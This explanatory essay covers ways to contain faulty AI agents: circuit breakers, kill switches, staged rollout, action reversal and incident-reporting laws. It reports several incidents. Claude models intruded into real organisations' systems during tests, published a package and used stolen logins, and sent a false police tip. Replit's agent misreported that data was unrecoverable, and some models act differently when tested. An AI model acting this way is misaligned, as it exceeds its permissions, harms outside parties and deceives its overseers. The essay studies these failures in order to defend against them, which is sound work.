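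If the rule-based managers and the language models all sell together, the cause is probably the market's set-up, and if only the language models do, it is probably the models. The summary sheet for BIS's *Project Logos* also lists studying how agents amplify stress and testing interventions. Breeden suggested that this work could examine guardrails such as circuit breakers, as well as building public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

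The project has no results yet. BIS (2026) lists it as ongoing, with a proof of concept and a report planned. The design also limits what the project can show, because asset managers choosing a portfolio act more slowly than the firms that passed futures among themselves in the Flash Crash. The findings will probably be more useful for understanding herding over days than a collapse within minutes.

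An earlier experiment gives some reason for optimism. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a standard laboratory trading game. Some markets had copies of a single model, and others had several different models. The agents kept prices near the asset's fundamental value and produced only small bubbles, while people playing such games consistently produce large ones. The agents' written strategies also varied less than people's.

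That lack of variety is worrying in a real market, where nobody knows the right price and traders who make the same estimate will also make the same mistake. It does no harm in a game whose traders can calculate what the asset is worth. The experiment also did not try to reproduce the conditions behind the 2010 crash, which required only a large seller and too few buyers, not a bubble.

### What a breaker needs outside markets

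A circuit breaker needs a quantity that reflects everyone's activity, a threshold for it, and somebody with the power to halt everyone. Share trading has all of these. Its price is public, its thresholds are in the rules, and exchanges can stop every order. Other uses of agents have them only within certain boundaries:

| Where the agents act | Quantity to measure | Who could halt them all |
|---|---|---|
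| Share trading | Price | The exchanges |
| One company's systems | Refunds paid, records deleted, requests refused | The company |
| One payment network | Payments and disputes | The network |
| Any system, but using one developer's hosted model | Requests to the model, flagged actions | The developer |
| The open web, using models from many developers | None that anyone collects | Nobody |

A breaker is practical within one company, and it can detect a fault that nobody could see in any single agent's log. Suppose a company runs 500 agents that each handle 20 tasks an hour, and one task in 1,000 normally leads to a request the system refuses. The company then has about 10 refusals an hour. If a badly worded new instruction raises the rate to one in 50, each agent produces a refusal only every two and a half hours, which nobody would notice, but together the agents produce 200 an hour. A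 breaker set at 30 an hour would trip after about nine minutes.

The developer of a hosted model comes closest to an exchange, since every request to the model goes through its computers. But a single switch for all its customers would stop the agent answering a hospital's phones along with the one sending false refunds. Developers would do better to have switches for one customer, one tool or one type of action. Even then, they can't switch off a model that people have downloaded and run themselves.

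On the open web, each site sees only its own visitors. If agents from several developers sent 1,000 police departments one false tip each, every department would see only one odd message. No authority oversees all the sites, but two research proposals would create one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) suggests separate channels for agents' traffic, which an operator could in principle close without cutting off human users. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) proposes that agents deal with one another inside sandbox economies, which are markets wholly or partly closed off from the human one. The operator of such a market could set thresholds and halt trading.

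Both ideas depend on agents staying in the channel or the sandbox. Honest businesses might accept that restriction in return for access to customers, but an agent that can use an ordinary website has little reason to use either one unless the site blocks it.

#### Stopping one agent

A breaker for a single agent is easier to build. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into types, which checks for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks a flagged action before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. That order matters because Knight and Citigroup both had alerts, but their systems kept running while staff worked out what the alerts meant.

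The classifier can stop only what it detects. It would probably have let the Philadelphia tip through, since the model in that test was supposed to have internet access. A cap on the number of outside addresses a test may contact can cover some of the gaps. In one of the security incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application (Fortune, 2026). A cap would have ended that run early, regardless of the model's reasoning. It would not have stopped the tip, which was one message to one site.

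A kill switch must also stop what the agent has already set in motion. The agent may have queued emails, started other agents or placed orders that a broker has accepted. The safest switch cancels the agent's passwords and discards any actions still waiting at the last point the company controls. Designers also need to plan for jobs that stop halfway. For example, an agent that moves customer records should copy them, check the copies and only then delete the originals, so that a halt at any moment leaves at least one complete set.

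### Staged release for a changed agent

CrowdStrike staged the release of changes to its code but not to its data files, and a company that runs agents could easily make the same mistake. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, written instructions, tools and permissions, and adding a single sentence to the instructions can change it as much as a new model can. A change to any of these therefore needs a staged release. Where the developer allows it, the company should also stay on a fixed version of the model, so that the developer's updates don't skip the stages.

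Staged rollout needs some adapting for AI agents. For an agent that pays refunds, a good first stage is a shadow run, in which the new version proposes refunds while the old version still pays them. Staff look into any differences between the two. The new version can then handle 1% of real requests, then 10%, then all of them. A shadow run would not have worked for CrowdStrike's files, which did harm as soon as a machine loaded them.

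#### Faults that show only sometimes

CrowdStrike's file crashed nearly every machine that used it, whereas an agent may do the same task correctly many times and then get it wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in hacking a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. But the result shows that a serious fault can be absent from most runs.

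If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of tasks at random, the number of tasks *n* that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

At the institute's rate of about 21%, a test needs 13 runs to have a 95% chance of showing the fault at least once. For a fault in one task in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 runs. A shop that handles 400 refund requests a day would take 75 days to reach that number if it tested on every request, and more than 20 years if it tested on 1% of them. A developer whose model does a million similar tasks a day would see the fault about 100 times a day if somebody checked the results.

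Small businesses therefore can't rely on their own staged releases to find rare faults. They need developers to report faults found across all their customers, and they need caps that keep each rare error small. A business can tolerate a one-in-10,000 fault that overpays a customer by $40, but not one that deletes the customer database, however rare it is.

#### Faults that show late

A crashed computer stops responding at once, but an agent's error may not show up in anything people monitor. If an agent files invoices under the wrong tax category, nobody may notice until the accounts are due. No practical wait between rollout stages would catch that, so the first group's work needs direct checks as well as error counts.

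Even a determined search can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests that Anthropic believed had no internet access. The company first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three cases. In August it noticed a set of records that the search had missed, and found a fourth case dating from January. It then searched about 481 million records, using a scan to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

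Fortune reported that none of the organisations had detected the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them. Without a search of the records, the intrusions might never have been discovered. A company that deletes its agents' records after 30 days would have lost the evidence of the January case long before August.

Staged release is also poor at catching faults that arise between agents. If 1% of a market's traders switch to a new model, they can't move the price much, so everything looks normal. Herding appears only once many have switched, at the end of the release. Simulations such as Project Logos are a better way to look for herding, though simulated traders may not behave like real ones. Breeden noted evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real situations, which makes shadow runs less reliable too.

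When a stage fails, the usual remedy is to restore the previous version, but Knight's experience shows that an old version can be dangerous when the systems around it have changed. Nobody has tested the old model with a new tool, so the company should save the model, instructions, tools and permissions together and restore them as a set. It should also check the agent's stored notes, because a restored agent may read what the faulty version wrote and carry on from there.

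### Undoing what the agent did

In another of the July incidents, Claude published a software package during a test. It was live for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose login details Claude then obtained and used. Taking the package down prevented new installations but did not stop the 15 copies already running, so someone had to find each one and change any passwords it had exposed.

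How far an action can be undone should decide where its main control goes:

| Kind of action | Example | What can undo it | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a record that has a recent backup | Restoring the record | Keep a log and check samples afterwards |
| Reversible for a while | An email held before sending, a file in a recycle bin | Cancelling before the hold ends | A hold longer than the time needed to notice an error |
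| Partly reversible | A payment to the wrong person | Asking for the money back | A cap beforehand |
| Irreversible | A leaked contract, a false public alert | Nothing | Permission and approval beforehand |

This order reduces effort as well as harm. If an agent makes 1,000 edits and sends three contracts in a day, a person can review each contract carefully before approving it and rely on backups to undo any bad edits.

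Companies can also move actions up the table. Deleted files can go to a recycle bin for a month, and outgoing emails can wait. In the example of the 500 agents, the breaker tripped after nine minutes. If every email waits for 15 minutes, none of the emails the fault produced will have left by then, and staff will have six minutes to cancel the oldest. A five-minute hold would let out those written in the first four minutes. The wait annoys customers who want an instant answer, so it makes sense to hold messages to strangers and send replies at once.

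Logging each action and the value it replaced makes errors much easier to reverse. The log must be stored where the agent cannot delete it, or the same mistake that damaged the data could erase the log too. A person or a simple, tested program should make the repair, not the agent that made the error. Replit's agent wrongly told its user that the deleted database could not be recovered. An agent that tends to work around obstacles might also do more damage while attempting a repair.

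Some systems are too important to depend on repair alone. Breeden, thinking mainly of cyberattacks, asked whether important financial firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild a core system quickly from scratch. Another idea was for one bank to take over another's basic services during a disruption, as in a Ukrainian programme that began in 2022. These measures work whether the damage came from an attacker, a bad update or a company's own agent. But duplicate systems are expensive, so they make much more sense for payments than for refunds at a shop.

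Reversing an agent's payment also raises a legal question. Breeden said that who is liable for an erroneous transaction and how to settle disputes are among the issues that regulators and industry still have to resolve. Until they do, a customer whose agent buys the wrong holiday may have no legal right to a refund, even if the payment can technically be reversed.

### Who has to report an agent's error

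The FCC requires a radio or television station to report any false alert it sends, even one that does no harm. Laws on AI incidents require reports only for much more serious events. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents are those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, sets deadlines for these reports.

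| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC false-alert rule | Stations and cable systems | Any false alert they sent | 24 hours after discovery |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable models | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days after learning of the incident, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model that causes injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
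| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Serious safety incidents | 72 hours |

The AI Act also has a reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the main rules for these systems. Most agents that shop, send emails or fill in forms fall outside the high-risk category.

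None of these AI rules would clearly have required Anthropic to report the Philadelphia tip, which injured nobody, damaged nothing and ended up in a spam folder. That was partly luck, since a more convincing message might have sent detectives after an innocent person. An FCC-style rule would have covered the tip, because such a rule depends on what the sender did, regardless of the outcome. Investigators learn as much from a near miss as from a disaster, and near misses are far more common.

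But reporting every agent error would overwhelm any regulator. A model that does a million tasks a day and errs once in every 10,000 makes 100 errors a day. Regulators could copy Regulation SCI's split between immediate notices and quarterly summaries. For agents, immediate notice could cover any unauthorised action on somebody else's system or any false statement to a public authority. That would include the Philadelphia tip, while a refund of the wrong amount could wait for the quarterly summary.

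Shorter reporting deadlines would have made little difference in Philadelphia. The police heard about the tip 81 days after the model sent it, and Anthropic didn't know about it for the first 72 of those days. A deadline of 24 hours from discovery would have moved the notice from 7 October to 29 September, only eight days earlier. The AI laws in the table share this weakness with the FCC's rule, because their deadlines also start at discovery.

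It would help more to require companies to keep a list of everything their agents send to outsiders (forms, emails, uploads, payments) and review it within a fixed time. The list would be far shorter than the full record of the agents' actions. With a weekly review, Anthropic could have found the tip by 25 July.

The reports also go to the wrong place if the aim is to limit harm. California's go to the state's emergency services office and the EU's to the AI Office, but in Philadelphia it was the police department that could delete the tip or warn its detectives. A company should tell the affected organisation first, without waiting to finish its investigation. According to Anthropic's report, the company told the department once its technical review was complete. A short message on 28 September saying that a tip from 18 July was false would have been enough to start with.

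Outsiders also cannot tell from a developer's own account what the developer missed. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that studies AI oversight, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification", Bot Mutiny reported. The hacking exercise is a better model in this respect because the AI Security Institute, which ran the test, published its own report on 4 August and its further investigation alongside Anthropic's in October.

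The two state laws place duties on developers, not on the businesses that use the agents. If a shop's agent sends 1,000 customers a false recall notice, neither law requires the shop to tell anyone, though the shop may have to report it under privacy law if the agent sends them somebody else's address. The developer may never find out about the false notice either, because to the developer the agent would appear to be writing ordinary emails.
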